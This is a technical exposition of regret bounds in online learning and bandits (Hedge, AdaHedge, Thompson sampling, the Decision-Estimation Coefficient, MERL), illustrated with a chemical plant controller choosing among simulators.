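The first term is ½√(T ln N). The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T, so the second term is also at most ½√(T ln N). The limit is therefore √(T ln N), or 263 for the plant. It holds at every round T, even if the learner is not given the length of the run in advance. This is √2 times the limit for a learner that is given T in advance.

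Both methods set η without using the losses, so the rate can be too low when the data are easy. If the best hypothesis has a small total loss L*, a much higher rate is safe. *Adaptive Hedge* (2011) gives the example of the constant rate √(2 ln N/L*), for which the regret is at most √(2L* ln N) + ln N. If the best of the 1,000 simulators loses 100 over the whole run, this bound is about 44. But setting this rate requires knowing L* before the run starts.

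The AdaHedge algorithm sets the rate from losses it has already observed. The proof of the two-term bound used Hoeffding's lemma to show that noise adds at most η/8 in a round. The exact amount is

$$\delta_t = \bar\ell_t + \frac{1}{\eta_t} \ln \sum_k w_{t-1}(k)\, e^{-\eta_t \ell_t(k)},$$

which de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, call the mixability gap. It is often much smaller than η/8. If all the hypotheses lose the same amount, or if nearly all the weight is already on one of them, it is close to zero. The learner can compute it after every round, so AdaHedge sets

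$$\eta_t = \frac{\ln N}{\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_{t-1}}.$$

The rate starts at infinity, which means following the leader, and falls only as the mixability gaps add up. This keeps the cost of the long list, (ln N)/η, equal to the noise cost so far, and the total regret is at most twice the sum of the gaps. Without any prior knowledge of T or L*, de Rooij and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{L^*(T - L^*)}{T}\ln N} + \frac{16}{3}\ln N + 2.$$

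For the plant, this is 91 if L* = 100. In the worst case, when the best simulator loses in half of all rounds, it is 302, somewhat more than the 263 for the falling rate. AdaHedge can also be run without knowing the range of the losses, because rescaling them all leaves its weights unchanged.

AdaHedge can still lower its learning rate unnecessarily. A few difficult early rounds reduce η, which spreads the weight more evenly. This makes later gaps larger and reduces η further. De Rooij and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses in which the first loses twice and then they take turns losing. The second stays one or two losses ahead, so a learner that follows the leader has a regret of at most 1. AdaHedge's regret is close to its worst case, because a lead of one or two losses has almost no effect on the weights once η is small. Their FlipFlop algorithm alternates between follow-the-leader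 and AdaHedge, switching whenever the gaps from one become too large compared with those from the other. Its regret is within a constant factor of the smaller of follow-the-leader's actual regret and AdaHedge's guarantee.

### Losses that allow a constant rate

For some losses, η can stay constant however long the run lasts. Log loss with η = 1 is one case, and squared error is another. Suppose the simulators forecast a pressure between 0 and 1, and the loss is (x − y)² for a forecast x and a reading y. Mourtada and Maillard state that η = 1/2 is then low enough for averaging to remove the noise term. To see why, differentiate $e^{-\eta(x-y)^2}$ twice with respect to x:

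$$\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\, e^{-\eta (x-y)^2} = \big(4\eta^2 (x-y)^2 - 2\eta\big)\, e^{-\eta (x-y)^2}.$$

This is never positive if (x − y)² ≤ 1/(2η). Since the forecast and the reading can differ by at most 1, the function is concave for every η up to 1/2. A concave function of an average is at least the average of the function, so if the controller forecasts the weighted average $\hat x_t$ of the simulators' forecasts,

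$$e^{-\eta (\hat x_t - y_t)^2} \ge \sum_k w_{t-1}(k)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(k)} = \frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}.$$

Taking logarithms and adding up over all rounds cancels every W except the first and the last, exactly as in the two-term proof, but without the η/8 per round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat x_t - y_t)^2 - L_T(k) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} = 2 \ln N.$$

The limit is 13.8 for 1,000 simulators and 27.6 for a million, however long the run. Foster and Rakhlin credit Vovk with a more elaborate way of combining forecasts, which allows η = 2 on this interval and lowers the limits to 3.5 and 6.9.

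Averaging the simulators' forecasts reduces the loss on the alternating sequence where Hedge did badly. One simulator always forecasts 0, another always forecasts 1, and the readings alternate between 0 and 1. Each simulator loses 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. With η = 1/2, the controller's average forecast alternates between 0.5 and either 0.38 or 0.62, depending on the first reading, and it loses only about 3,190. The controller still shifts weight toward the wrong simulator after every odd round, but forecasting near the middle reduces its loss by more than these shifts add.

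The lower rate designed for arbitrary bounded losses would be a mistake in this setting, because with η = 0.074 the limit would be (ln N)/η = 93 instead of 13.8. As with log loss, the constant limit holds only if the controller uses the average forecast. If it draws one simulator at random instead, the noise term returns.

### When one hypothesis is better on average

In the coin-toss example, the best simulator was only lucky, since all of them had the same expected loss. A list that contains one truly better simulator is an easier problem. Mourtada and Gaïffas (who write M for N) study losses that are independent from round to round, with a gap Δ: the mean loss of the best hypothesis is lower than that of every other by at least Δ. They measure regret against the hypothesis with the lowest mean loss. If N is at least 3, the falling rate η_t = 2√(ln N/t) then guarantees

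$$\text{regret} \le \frac{4 \ln N + 25}{\Delta}$$

for every T. The learner doesn't need to know Δ, or even that a gap exists.

The proof divides the run into two phases. For roughly the first (ln N)/Δ² rounds, noise can hide the best hypothesis. The worst-case limit of √(t ln N) applies, and after that many rounds it amounts to about (ln N)/Δ. From then on, the best hypothesis very probably leads each of the others by at least Δt/2, so that the total weight of all the others is at most

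$$N e^{-\eta_t \Delta t/2} = N e^{-\Delta\sqrt{t \ln N}}.$$

This shrinks fast enough for the remaining regret to stay bounded, even if the run never ends. With 1,000 simulators and Δ = 0.1, the second phase of the proof begins at about round 5,500, when the wrong simulators together have a weight of about three millionths. By then the learning rate has fallen, but only in proportion to 1/√t, while the lead has grown in proportion to t.

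A constant rate tuned to T doesn't have this property. In an extreme case, one simulator always loses 0 and the other 999 always lose 1, so Δ = 1. Hedge with a constant rate needs about (ln N)/η rounds to move most of its weight to the right simulator, and its regret is about the same number. The regret is 93 when the rate is tuned to T = 10,000. For T = 1,000,000, the tuned rate is ten times lower and the regret is 929, although the problem is no harder. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the regret in this example is of order √(T ln N), and that restarting with doubled horizons has the same weakness, because every restart discards the weights learned so far.

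The table compares the methods for N = 1,000 and T = 10,000. The middle column gives the upper bound on regret for any losses between 0 and 1, and the last column gives the regret in the extreme case.

| How the learner sets η | Limit for any losses | One simulator always loses 0, the rest 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, tuned to T | 186 | 93 |
| Restarts with doubled horizons | 504 | 290 |
| Falling, 2√(ln N/t) | 263 | 3 |
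| AdaHedge | 302 | 1.5 |

So the falling rate is worth considering even when T is known. It raises the worst-case limit by 41%, but can greatly reduce the regret when one hypothesis is clearly better. Mourtada and Gaïffas recommend it for this reason. In their simulation with ten hypotheses and Δ = 0.1, the regret of the falling rate stayed small and levelled off, close to the results for AdaHedge and for following the leader. The constant rate and the restarts did worse.

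The worst-case limit is sometimes more useful than the gap-dependent one. For 1,000 simulators and Δ = 0.1, the gap-dependent limit is 526, twice the plant's worst-case limit of 263, and it becomes the lower of the two only after about 40,000 rounds. Mourtada and Gaïffas also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order (ln N)/Δ, but their lower bound is (ln N)/(256Δ), which is only 0.27 in this example. The upper and lower bounds therefore grow at the same rate with N and 1/Δ, but they are too far apart to give a good estimate of the regret itself.

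A very small gap can also make the falling rate much worse than necessary. If the engineers use a fine grid of physical constants, the best simulator will have neighbours that are almost as good, and Δ will be tiny. These neighbours usually make nearly the same errors as the best simulator, so the difference between their losses contains little noise. A higher rate could therefore separate them safely, but the falling rate does not adjust to the low noise. Mourtada and Gaïffas construct a problem of this kind in which the falling rate has regret of order √(T ln N), while methods whose bounds depend on the observed squared differences in loss achieve order ln N.

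### Dependent and heavy-tailed losses

Successive readings from a plant aren't independent, but the result doesn't strictly require independence. Mourtada and Gaïffas extend it to any losses for which the best hypothesis has an expected advantage of at least Δ in every round, given the earlier rounds. This adds a term of order ln(1/Δ)/Δ to the bound. The condition is demanding, because a simulator that is best on average may still be predictably worse than another in some situations, such as whenever the plant starts up.

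*From Many Models, One* (2025), a study of macroeconomic forecasting, replaces it with the assumption that the influence of past losses fades quickly enough over time. With the falling rate, regret again has a limit that does not depend on T and depends on N only through terms of order (ln N)/Δ. But the limit also contains a term of at least 80/Δ², which is 8,000 when Δ = 0.1. The plant would then have to run for roughly ten million rounds before this guarantee improved on √(T ln N). The study's simulations suggest that the limit is pessimistic, since the average regret hardly changed when the losses became more dependent.

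Restarts can also work for losses with a gap if the learner restarts in response to the observed losses instead of on a fixed schedule. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) combines a falling rate with an estimate of the regret that doubles only when the observed losses exceed it. The resulting algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, designed mainly to protect a trusted baseline, has a regret of order (ln N)(ln T)²/Δ for independent losses and √(T ln N)(ln T)² in the worst case. For T = 10,000, the extra factor (ln T)² is about 85, so these guarantees are much weaker than those of the plain falling rate.

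All these limits, apart from those for log loss, assume that losses are bounded. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, drop that assumption and allow rare losses of any size, as with financial returns or electricity prices. They assume only that the mean of |loss|^(1+ε) is bounded for some ε between 0 and 1. If that bound is 1, the best possible worst-case regret is of order

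$$T^{\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}} (\ln N)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}},$$

and the best possible regret with a gap is of order (ln N)/Δ^(1/ε). With ε = 1, which means that the losses have a bounded mean square, these are the familiar √(T ln N) and (ln N)/Δ. With ε = 1/2, a run ten times as long has 4.6 times the regret instead of 3.2 times, and halving the gap quadruples the regret instead of doubling it. A longer list costs relatively less than before in the worst case, because ln N now enters only as a cube root.

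A badly scaled learning rate can make regret grow as a power of N rather than logarithmically. Shibukawa and Ito prove that this can happen with two earlier algorithms, designed for ε = 1, when ε is smaller. With ε = 1/2, the extra factor is roughly N^(1/6), which is about 3 for 1,000 hypotheses and 10 for a million. Both algorithms discard extremely large losses when they update the weights, but still include the squares of those losses in the running total that sets the learning rate. A single extreme loss can therefore keep the rate too low for a long time.

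Shibukawa and Ito fix this by adding only min(x²/s, |x|) to the total for each loss difference x, where s is the current scale. A large spike then counts in proportion to its size instead of its square. Their algorithm achieves the best order of worst-case regret without knowing ε or the bound on the mean. A second algorithm, which doesn't need to know them either, comes close to the best order both in the worst case and with a gap, but its bound has ln(NT) in place of ln N.

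## What changes when the learner sees only the results of its own actions?

A controller that sets the valves itself can tell two simulators apart only when they predict different results for the setting it chose. The controller's regret therefore depends on how much reward it must give up to get informative results, as well as on how many hypotheses it starts with.

### The price of information

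Suppose there are N = 1,000 equally likely environments and 1,000 actions. In environment k, action k gives a reward of 1 in every round and every other action gives 0. A failed try of one action rules out one environment and leaves the rest equally likely, so the learner can do no better than try the actions one after another. It makes an average of 499.5 failed tries, or about N/2, before it finds the right action, and each failed try adds 1 to its regret.

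If there is one more action that always gives a reward of 0 but displays the number k, the learner takes it once, loses 1, and earns the full reward from then on. With a million environments it would still lose only 1, compared with about 500,000 on average without the extra action.

A Bayesian forecaster has the same total log loss in both cases. If the learner fails m times and then succeeds, the forecaster's probabilities for those results multiply to

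$$\frac{N-m}{N} \times \frac{1}{N-m} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

The forecaster also gives probability 1/N to whatever number the extra action displays, so the total log loss is ln N = 6.9 whether the learner uses that action or only ordinary tries. This is the amount of information the learner needs to identify the environment. The extra action supplies all of it in one round, while the first ordinary try supplies 0.008 on average.

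In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) discuss revealing actions of this kind under the name "cheating code". Some standard methods, such as optimistic ones, never take these actions. An optimistic method chooses the action whose reward could be highest given the evidence so far, and the revealing action gives no reward in any environment. Foster and Rakhlin conclude that, for some lists of hypotheses, optimism is not the best rule.

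### Thompson sampling and the information ratio

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one hypothesis from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The probability that it takes an action therefore equals the posterior probability that the action is best. Muehlebach and colleagues use a version with added noise for continuous control, and Kosoy combines posterior sampling with an advisor.

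Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, put a price on information. Let A* be the best action for the true environment, $A_t$ the learner's action and $Y_t$ what it observes. The learner's uncertainty about A* is the entropy

$$H(A^*) = -\sum_a P(A^* = a) \ln P(A^* = a),$$

and $I_t$ is the amount by which it expects round t to reduce that entropy. The information ratio is

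$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_t[r_t(A^*) - r_t(A_t)]\big)^2}{I_t},$$

the square of the round's expected regret divided by the information gained. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes it as roughly a cost per bit. In the example with 1,000 environments, the first ordinary try has a ratio of 126, and the revealing action would have a ratio of 0.14.

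If $\Gamma_t$ never exceeds some number Γ, a limit on regret follows in three steps. The expected regret in round t is $\sqrt{\Gamma_t I_t}$ by definition, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le \sqrt{\Gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{I_t} \le \sqrt{\Gamma\, T\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t} \le \sqrt{\Gamma \cdot H(A^*) \cdot T}.$$

The second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The third holds because entropy starts at H(A*) and cannot fall below zero, so the total expected reduction is at most H(A*).

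The number of hypotheses N affects the bound only through H(A*), which is at most ln N and can be much smaller. Suppose the controller has ten valve settings, each of which affects only the reward in its own round. H(A*) is then at most ln 10 = 2.3, however many simulators there are. If the engineers already give one setting a 95% chance of being best and divide the remaining 5% equally among the others, H(A*) is 0.31. Russo and Van Roy emphasise this dependence on prior knowledge because nearly all earlier bounds depended only on the set of possible models, not on how likely each one was.

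Under full information, Γ is at most 1/2. To see why, let p(a) be the probability that action a is best, given the evidence so far. Thompson sampling takes a with the same probability, and independently of which action really is best, so its expected regret in the round is

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r(a) \mid A^* = a] - \mathbb{E}[r(a)]\big).$$

Each bracket is the amount by which the expected reward of a would rise if the learner found out that a was best. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits that rise to $\sqrt{D_a/2}$, where $D_a$ is the divergence between the learner's forecast of the observation with that knowledge and its forecast without it. Under full information the observation is the same whatever the learner does, so the average of $D_a$ over all actions is exactly $I_t$. An average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The expected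 regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{I_t/2}$, which means that Γ ≤ 1/2 and

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le \sqrt{\frac{H(A^*)\,T}{2}} \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

This is the limit for Hedge with the best constant learning rate, which is 186 for the plant. Hedge's guarantee holds for every sequence of losses, while Russo and Van Roy's holds on average over environments drawn from the prior.

If the learner sees only the result of its own action, it observes the reward of a only when it takes a. The matching term in $I_t$ then has weight p(a)² instead of p(a), and making up for the missing factor of p(a) raises the bound on Γ by a factor of up to K, the number of actions. Russo and Van Roy prove that Γ ≤ K/2. Γ can be much smaller when the actions are related. If every expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights, each result gives information about all the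 weights, and Γ ≤ d/2. The table gives the limits for T = 10,000 rounds and 1,000 actions that are equally likely to be best.

| What one action reveals | Limit on Γ | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards of all actions | 1/2 | 186 |
| One reward, a weighted sum of 10 known features | 5 | 588 |
| One reward, unrelated to the others | 500 | 5,877 |

The last bound is very loose for the example with 1,000 environments, each with only one rewarding action, where the average regret is 499.5. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is exact only if every round yields the same amount of information, but here the learner finds out which environment it is in within 1,000 rounds and has no further regret.

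Later work keeps the same structure but changes the ratio or the setting. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) uses a scale-sensitive version of the ratio to get limits that depend on the total loss of the best action instead of T. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) applies the ratio to actions that either succeed or fail.

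### Feel-Good Thompson Sampling

Results can be good on average over the prior but very poor in one particular environment. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 0.5 under every hypothesis. The second gives a reward of 1 under the true hypothesis but at most 0.4 under the other N − 1. Thompson sampling takes the second action only when it draws the true hypothesis, which has probability 1/N. Every other draw leads to the first action, whose result doesn't change the weights.

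With 1,000 hypotheses, the learner waits about 1,000 rounds before it tries the better action and loses about 500 in reward. With a million, it has only a 1% chance of trying that action within 10,000 rounds. This is consistent with Russo and Van Roy's bound, which limits average regret when the true hypothesis is drawn from the prior. The second action is then best with probability only 1/N, and for N = 1,000 the bound is about 9.

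Zhang's remedy is to favour hypotheses that promise high rewards. Let $f_k(a)$ be the expected reward of action a under hypothesis k. The update becomes

$$w_t(k) \propto w_{t-1}(k)\, \exp\!\Big(-\eta\,\big(f_k(a_t) - r_t\big)^2 + \lambda \min\!\big(b, \max_a f_k(a)\big)\Big),$$

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the bonus and b caps it. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary Thompson sampling with squared prediction error as the loss. In the example, the true hypothesis promises 1 and the others promise 0.5, so its weight grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda/2}$ relative to theirs even in rounds when the learner takes the first action. With λ = 0.01, the average wait falls from 1,000 rounds to about 300 for 1,000 hypotheses, and from a million rounds to about 1,600 for a million.

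The learning rate η has to be lower here than Bayes' rule would suggest. Suppose hypothesis k is wrong by u about the expected reward of the action taken. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we leave the bonus aside, the update multiplies k's weight relative to that of the true hypothesis by a random factor whose mean is at most

$$e^{-\eta(1 - \eta/2)\,u^2}.$$

For Gaussian noise of variance σ² = 0.25, the largest that Zhang's assumptions allow, the Bayesian learning rate 1/(2σ²) is 2. At η = 2 the exponent is zero, so the relative weight of a wrong hypothesis need not shrink on average. It shrinks in most runs, but misleading rewards in rare runs can raise it enough to keep the mean at 1. At η = 1/4, the highest rate in Zhang's main result for K actions, the exponent is −0.22u², so the mean shrinks with every informative round.

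A very low η is also costly, because the learner then reacts too weakly to the rewards it sees. When the true reward function is on the list, Zhang's bound reduces to

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\lambda K T}{\eta} + 6\lambda T + \frac{\ln N}{\lambda}.$$

With η = 1/4 and the best λ, this is at most $4\sqrt{(K+2)\,T \ln N}$. The bound holds in every environment on the list, even if an adversary chooses a context before each round. A context is something the learner sees before it acts, such as the quality of the day's raw material. For two actions, the bound is 2,103 with 1,000 hypotheses and 2,974 with a million. In Zhang's example, ordinary Thompson sampling loses less than 2,103 with 1,000 hypotheses but about 4,975 with a million.

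Zhang also simulated a problem with 100 unknown coefficients, using η = 1 and three positive values of λ, and found that the bonus could reduce regret. He suggests starting with a large λ and then reducing it to zero, though his analysis covers only a constant λ.

### The Decision-Estimation Coefficient

Thompson sampling would never take the revealing action in the first example, since that action is not the best one in any environment. Foster, Kakade and colleagues propose a method that can take it. In each round the learner forms an estimate $\hat M$ of the environment, and then chooses its action probabilities p to minimise its regret in the worst case, with a discount for whatever it would learn. The value of this minimisation is the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, or DEC:

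$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\hat M) = \min_{p} \max_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\Big[ f_k(a_k) - f_k(a) - \gamma\, D_H^2\big(p_k(\cdot \mid a),\, \hat M(\cdot \mid a)\big) \Big].$$

Here $a_k$ is the best action under hypothesis k, and $f_k(a_k) - f_k(a)$ is the regret of action a if k is true. The squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_y \big(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\big)^2,$$

measures how clearly the result of a would show that the estimate was wrong. It never exceeds 2 or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The coefficient is small if, whichever hypothesis is true, the learner has a choice of actions that either loses little or exposes the error in its estimate.

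The algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D), repeats three steps. It estimates the environment from past results, solves the minimisation for p, and draws an action from p. For a finite list, the estimate can be the Bayesian mixture given by exponential weights. The proof takes only a few lines. The maximum covers the true hypothesis, so the expected regret in each round is at most $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ plus γ times the squared distance between the truth and the estimate. The divergences between the truth and the mixture add up to at most ln N in expectation, and so do the squared distances. Writing $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ for the largest value over all possible mixtures, we get

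$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le T \cdot \mathrm{dec}_\gamma + \gamma \ln N.$$

A larger value of the parameter γ makes the learner follow its estimate more closely and explore less, so each error in the estimate adds more regret. Under full information, the DEC is of order 1/γ, so the bound is T/γ + γ ln N up to constants. This has the same form as Hedge's two-term bound, with γ in place of 1/η.

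For K unrelated actions, Foster and Rakhlin show that the version with squared differences in mean reward is at most K/(4γ). The same limit holds for the Hellinger version if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Choosing the best γ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le \sqrt{K\,T \ln N}.$$

If the plant has ten valve settings that affect only the current round, the regret bound over 10,000 rounds is 831 with 1,000 simulators and 1,175 with a million. Russo and Van Roy's bound for the same ten settings is at most 339 for any number of simulators, but it applies only to regret averaged over the prior.

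In the example of 1,000 environments with one rewarded action each, the DEC is zero once γ reaches about 1.7, provided the revealing action is available. If no environment has more than half of the weight, the revealing action clearly separates the true environment from the mixture. If one environment does, its rewarded action is either optimal or very informative. The upper bound on regret is then about 1.7 × 6.9 = 11.8 for any number of rounds. Without the revealing action, the DEC for equal weights stays positive until γ reaches about 340, and the upper bound over 10,000 rounds cannot be lower than about 2,350.

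Foster, Kakade and colleagues also use a version of the DEC to prove lower bounds on regret that hold for every algorithm. Suppose there are K unrelated actions, and each gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except that one may do so with probability 1/2 + Δ. The learner can detect the better action only by trying it, and one try gives a squared distance of order Δ². Averaged over the K actions, the squared distance per round is of order Δ²/K, while the regret per round is about Δ. The DEC is therefore at least of order Δ − γΔ²/K. Setting Δ in proportion to K/γ makes this of order K/γ, which leads to a lower bound of order √(KT) on regret.

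The Hellinger distance matters because a result can contain information that has almost no effect on the average reward. In another of their examples, the reward of the correct action has a few extra digits, far to the right of the decimal point, that identify the action as correct. These digits barely change the average reward, but a learner that reads them needs to try each action only once. For the same reason, a learner that controls a process over several steps should record the intermediate states. If it sees only the total reward of each episode, the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, even when there are few states and actions.

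When there are K unrelated actions, the minimisation has an exact solution, in which an action's probability falls as its estimated reward drops further below the highest estimate. Foster and Rakhlin report that a method based on this rule, SquareCB, is part of the Vowpal Wabbit software and Meta's Pearl library, and that Uber, Adyen and Expedia have documented uses of it.

Foster, Golowich and colleagues combine E2D with Zhang's bonus for hypotheses that predict high rewards. This lets the learner use weaker measures of estimation error, which helps when it models only the long-run value of actions rather than every transition between states. They find that the bonus offers no improvement when the error measure is symmetric, like the Hellinger distance, but can help greatly when it is asymmetric.

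### Learning in arbitrary environments

Hypotheses can also describe environments that never return to the same situation. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, allow N arbitrary environments in which the next observation may depend on the entire history. They count poor steps instead of regret. A step is poor if the learner's policy has an expected future reward more than ε below the best possible from that point. Later rewards count for less, and τ stands for the effective horizon, roughly the number of future rounds that still matter. (In their notation τ is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a discount factor unrelated to the γ of the DEC.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of poor steps in their algorithm is at most of order

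$$\frac{N \tau^3}{\varepsilon^2}\, \ln^2 \frac{N\tau}{\delta\varepsilon},$$

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Doubling the list therefore slightly more than doubles the bound.

The algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), keeps a list of environments that are still plausible. At each decision point, it looks for the two listed environments whose predictions differ most for the reward of a single policy over the next stretch of rounds. It considers only policies that are optimal for at least one candidate environment. If the difference is larger than ε/4, the learner follows that policy for the whole stretch and compares the actual reward with both predictions. Otherwise, it acts optimally for the first environment still on the list. This is safe when the true environment is also on the list, because all the remaining environments then predict nearly the same reward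 for each policy considered.

MERL has to test predictions of reward because it cannot count how often one situation follows another. In an environment that depends on the whole history, no situation occurs twice. For each hypothesis, the algorithm adds up the prediction errors in the direction that would count against it. After n tests, chance alone produces a total error of order √n, while a consistent error produces a total proportional to n. MERL rejects a hypothesis when its total is too large for chance to explain.

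The factor of N comes from testing hypotheses in pairs. Whenever the algorithm explores, the true value lies between the two predictions, so at least one prediction is wrong by more than ε/8. The algorithm eliminates a hypothesis with errors of that size after on the order of τ²/ε² tests, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, each test exposes only one wrong hypothesis, so N hypotheses need about N times as many tests, and each test takes about τ rounds. The proof is harder than this outline suggests because the learner can't tell which of the two predictions is wrong.

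*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) bounded the number of poor steps in deterministic environments and left error bounds for random ones to future work. Lattimore and colleagues later supplied such a bound and showed that its dependence on N is close to the best possible. Their lower bound uses N environments with four states and N actions, where a different action is slightly better in each environment. Trying one action gives no information about the others, much as in the first example, and every algorithm must take on the order of (Nτ³/ε²) ln(1/δ) poor steps in at least one of these environments.

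This bound is far too pessimistic for many lists. If the hypotheses form a fine grid over all Markov decision processes with a given number of states, N grows exponentially with the number of states, but Lattimore and colleagues note that the true sample complexity grows at most quadratically. One observed transition is evidence about a large share of the hypotheses in such a grid. The plant's simulators overlap in the same way, since a single gauge reading can be evidence about a physical constant that they all share. The bound's constants are also so large that it allows more than 65 million exploration phases for 1,000 hypotheses. This makes it useful for its rate of growth, but not as a forecast for a 10,000-round run.

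Counting poor steps is also a flawed measure of performance. A learner that cracks the pressure vessel may never make another poor step, because from then on no policy can do better. Lattimore and colleagues point out that an algorithm designed to minimise poor steps might therefore enter a trap deliberately in some environments. MERL does not do this, but its low count of poor steps still doesn't guarantee low regret.

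### When is the factor ln N necessary?

The upper bounds based on the DEC contain ln N, but the lower bounds do not. Foster, Golowich and colleagues explain that the lower bounds reflect the difficulty that decision-making adds, but not the difficulty of estimation. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows other gaps between the upper and lower bounds, but not this one. Foster and Rakhlin likewise describe the upper bounds as optimal apart from the contribution of estimation. Whether the ln N is unavoidable therefore depends on the problem.

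With contexts, the ln N factor can be unavoidable. Zhang cites a lower bound of order √(KT ln N) for K actions and a general list of N reward functions. Linear rewards are another case. For d unknown coefficients, the DEC gives a lower bound of order √(dT), but the best achievable regret is of order d√T. The missing factor of √d matches the contribution of estimation error, because a grid with s values for each coefficient has $s^d$ members, and the logarithm of that number is d ln s.

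Without contexts, a learner with few actions can avoid the logarithm by ignoring the list. If the plant has ten valve settings that affect only the current round, the controller can estimate ten average rewards, so the problem is no harder with a million simulators than with a thousand. The logarithm of the number of actions is also unnecessary. *A Bit Better?* (2021) shows that measuring information differently removes a factor of √((ln K)/4) from the limit for Thompson sampling. Russo and Van Roy's worst-case limit then becomes √(2KT), which is 447 for ten settings over 10,000 rounds. No method can improve on the order √(KT), so the remaining dependence on K is necessary.

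The logarithm is also unnecessary when one result can reveal a lot, as with the revealing action, where the E2D bound is 11.8 but the learner needs to lose only 1. The logarithm can shrink if many hypotheses differ only in ways that don't affect the rewards. Foster, Golowich and colleagues note that, for problems without states or contexts and with Gaussian noise, N can be the number of different mean-reward functions instead of the number of full models. If two simulators disagree about a gauge reading but agree about the average reward of every valve setting, they count as one.

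Regret is lower here too when many hypotheses are near-duplicates, as it is for Hedge. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) observes that identifying the exact hypothesis in a large set takes a great deal of information, while learning a "blurry" version of it can be enough for low regret. If the same valve settings earn almost the same rewards under a group of simulators, the controller needs to find only the right group, and it loses little per round by not knowing which member is correct.

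## How do the bounds apply to a dynamical system that cannot be reset?

A chemical plant does not start afresh after a mistake. If a wrong model leads the controller to overheat the reactor, the next model it tries has to begin with an overheated reactor. Lattimore and colleagues allowed for this, but their bound grows in proportion to N. Muehlebach and colleagues recover the logarithm by assuming more about the plant. With d adjustable inputs, such as valves, the regret in their theorem is of order

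$$\frac{d\,(\ln T + \ln N)}{\Delta}.$$

The gap Δ here measures how clearly small random changes to the inputs separate the wrong models from the true one. Regret is the expected total cost minus Tγ, where γ is the long-run average cost of the policy that the engineers assigned to the true model. The theorem holds whichever model on the list is true, not just on average over a prior.

### Sampling a model and disturbing the inputs

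The plant's next state is $s_{t+1} = f_*(s_t, a_t) + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. Each model k has its own function $f_k$ and comes with a policy $\pi_k$. The controller scores the models by their past prediction errors:

$$E_t(k) = \sum_{j<t} \frac{|s_{j+1} - f_k(s_j, a_j)|^2}{1 + |(s_j, a_j)|^2/b^2}.$$

The denominator reduces the influence of rounds with extreme states or inputs. An error made when the state and input together have size b counts half as much as the same error when both are near zero.

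Every M rounds, the controller draws a model with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta E_t(k)}$, and it keeps that model for the whole block. In each round it applies the model's policy plus random noise,

$$a_t = \pi_k(s_t) + \xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is Gaussian with variance $v_j$ in block j. The noise shrinks over time according to

$$v_j = \frac{4}{\eta \Delta M}\left(\frac{2}{j} + \frac{\ln N}{j^2}\right).$$

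Engineers can set the schedule without knowing how long the plant will run, because it doesn't depend on T. They do need a value for Δ, which they may not know.

The noise is necessary because a wrong model can make the same predictions as the true one under the policy in use. Suppose a plant has one state s and one input a. The true model predicts that the next state will be s + a, and a wrong model predicts 0.75s + 0.5a. The engineers assigned the policy a = −s to the true model and the gentler policy a = −0.5s to the wrong one. Under the gentler policy, both models predict a next state of 0.5s, so no reading can distinguish them while the controller uses it. Staying with that policy would make the average squared deviation a third higher than under a = −s. If the controller adds noise ξ to the input, the two predictions differ by 0.5ξ, and their mean squared difference is a quarter of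 the noise variance.

### What the assumptions rule out

The first assumption requires a cost-to-go function V(s), which limits the extra cost still to come from state s if the controller uses the right policy from then on. Under that policy, for some constant C, it must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})] \le V(s_t) + \gamma - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}_t] + C\,d\,v_t.$$

Without input noise, summing this over the rest of the run bounds the total cost above γ per round by V(s_t) plus a constant. V is assumed to be finite in every state, so the right policy can recover from any state at a finite cost. This rules out traps such as a cracked pressure vessel that adds to the cost in every later round, which would make V infinite. The assumption also excludes plants in which a slight disturbance of the input makes the expected cost infinite.

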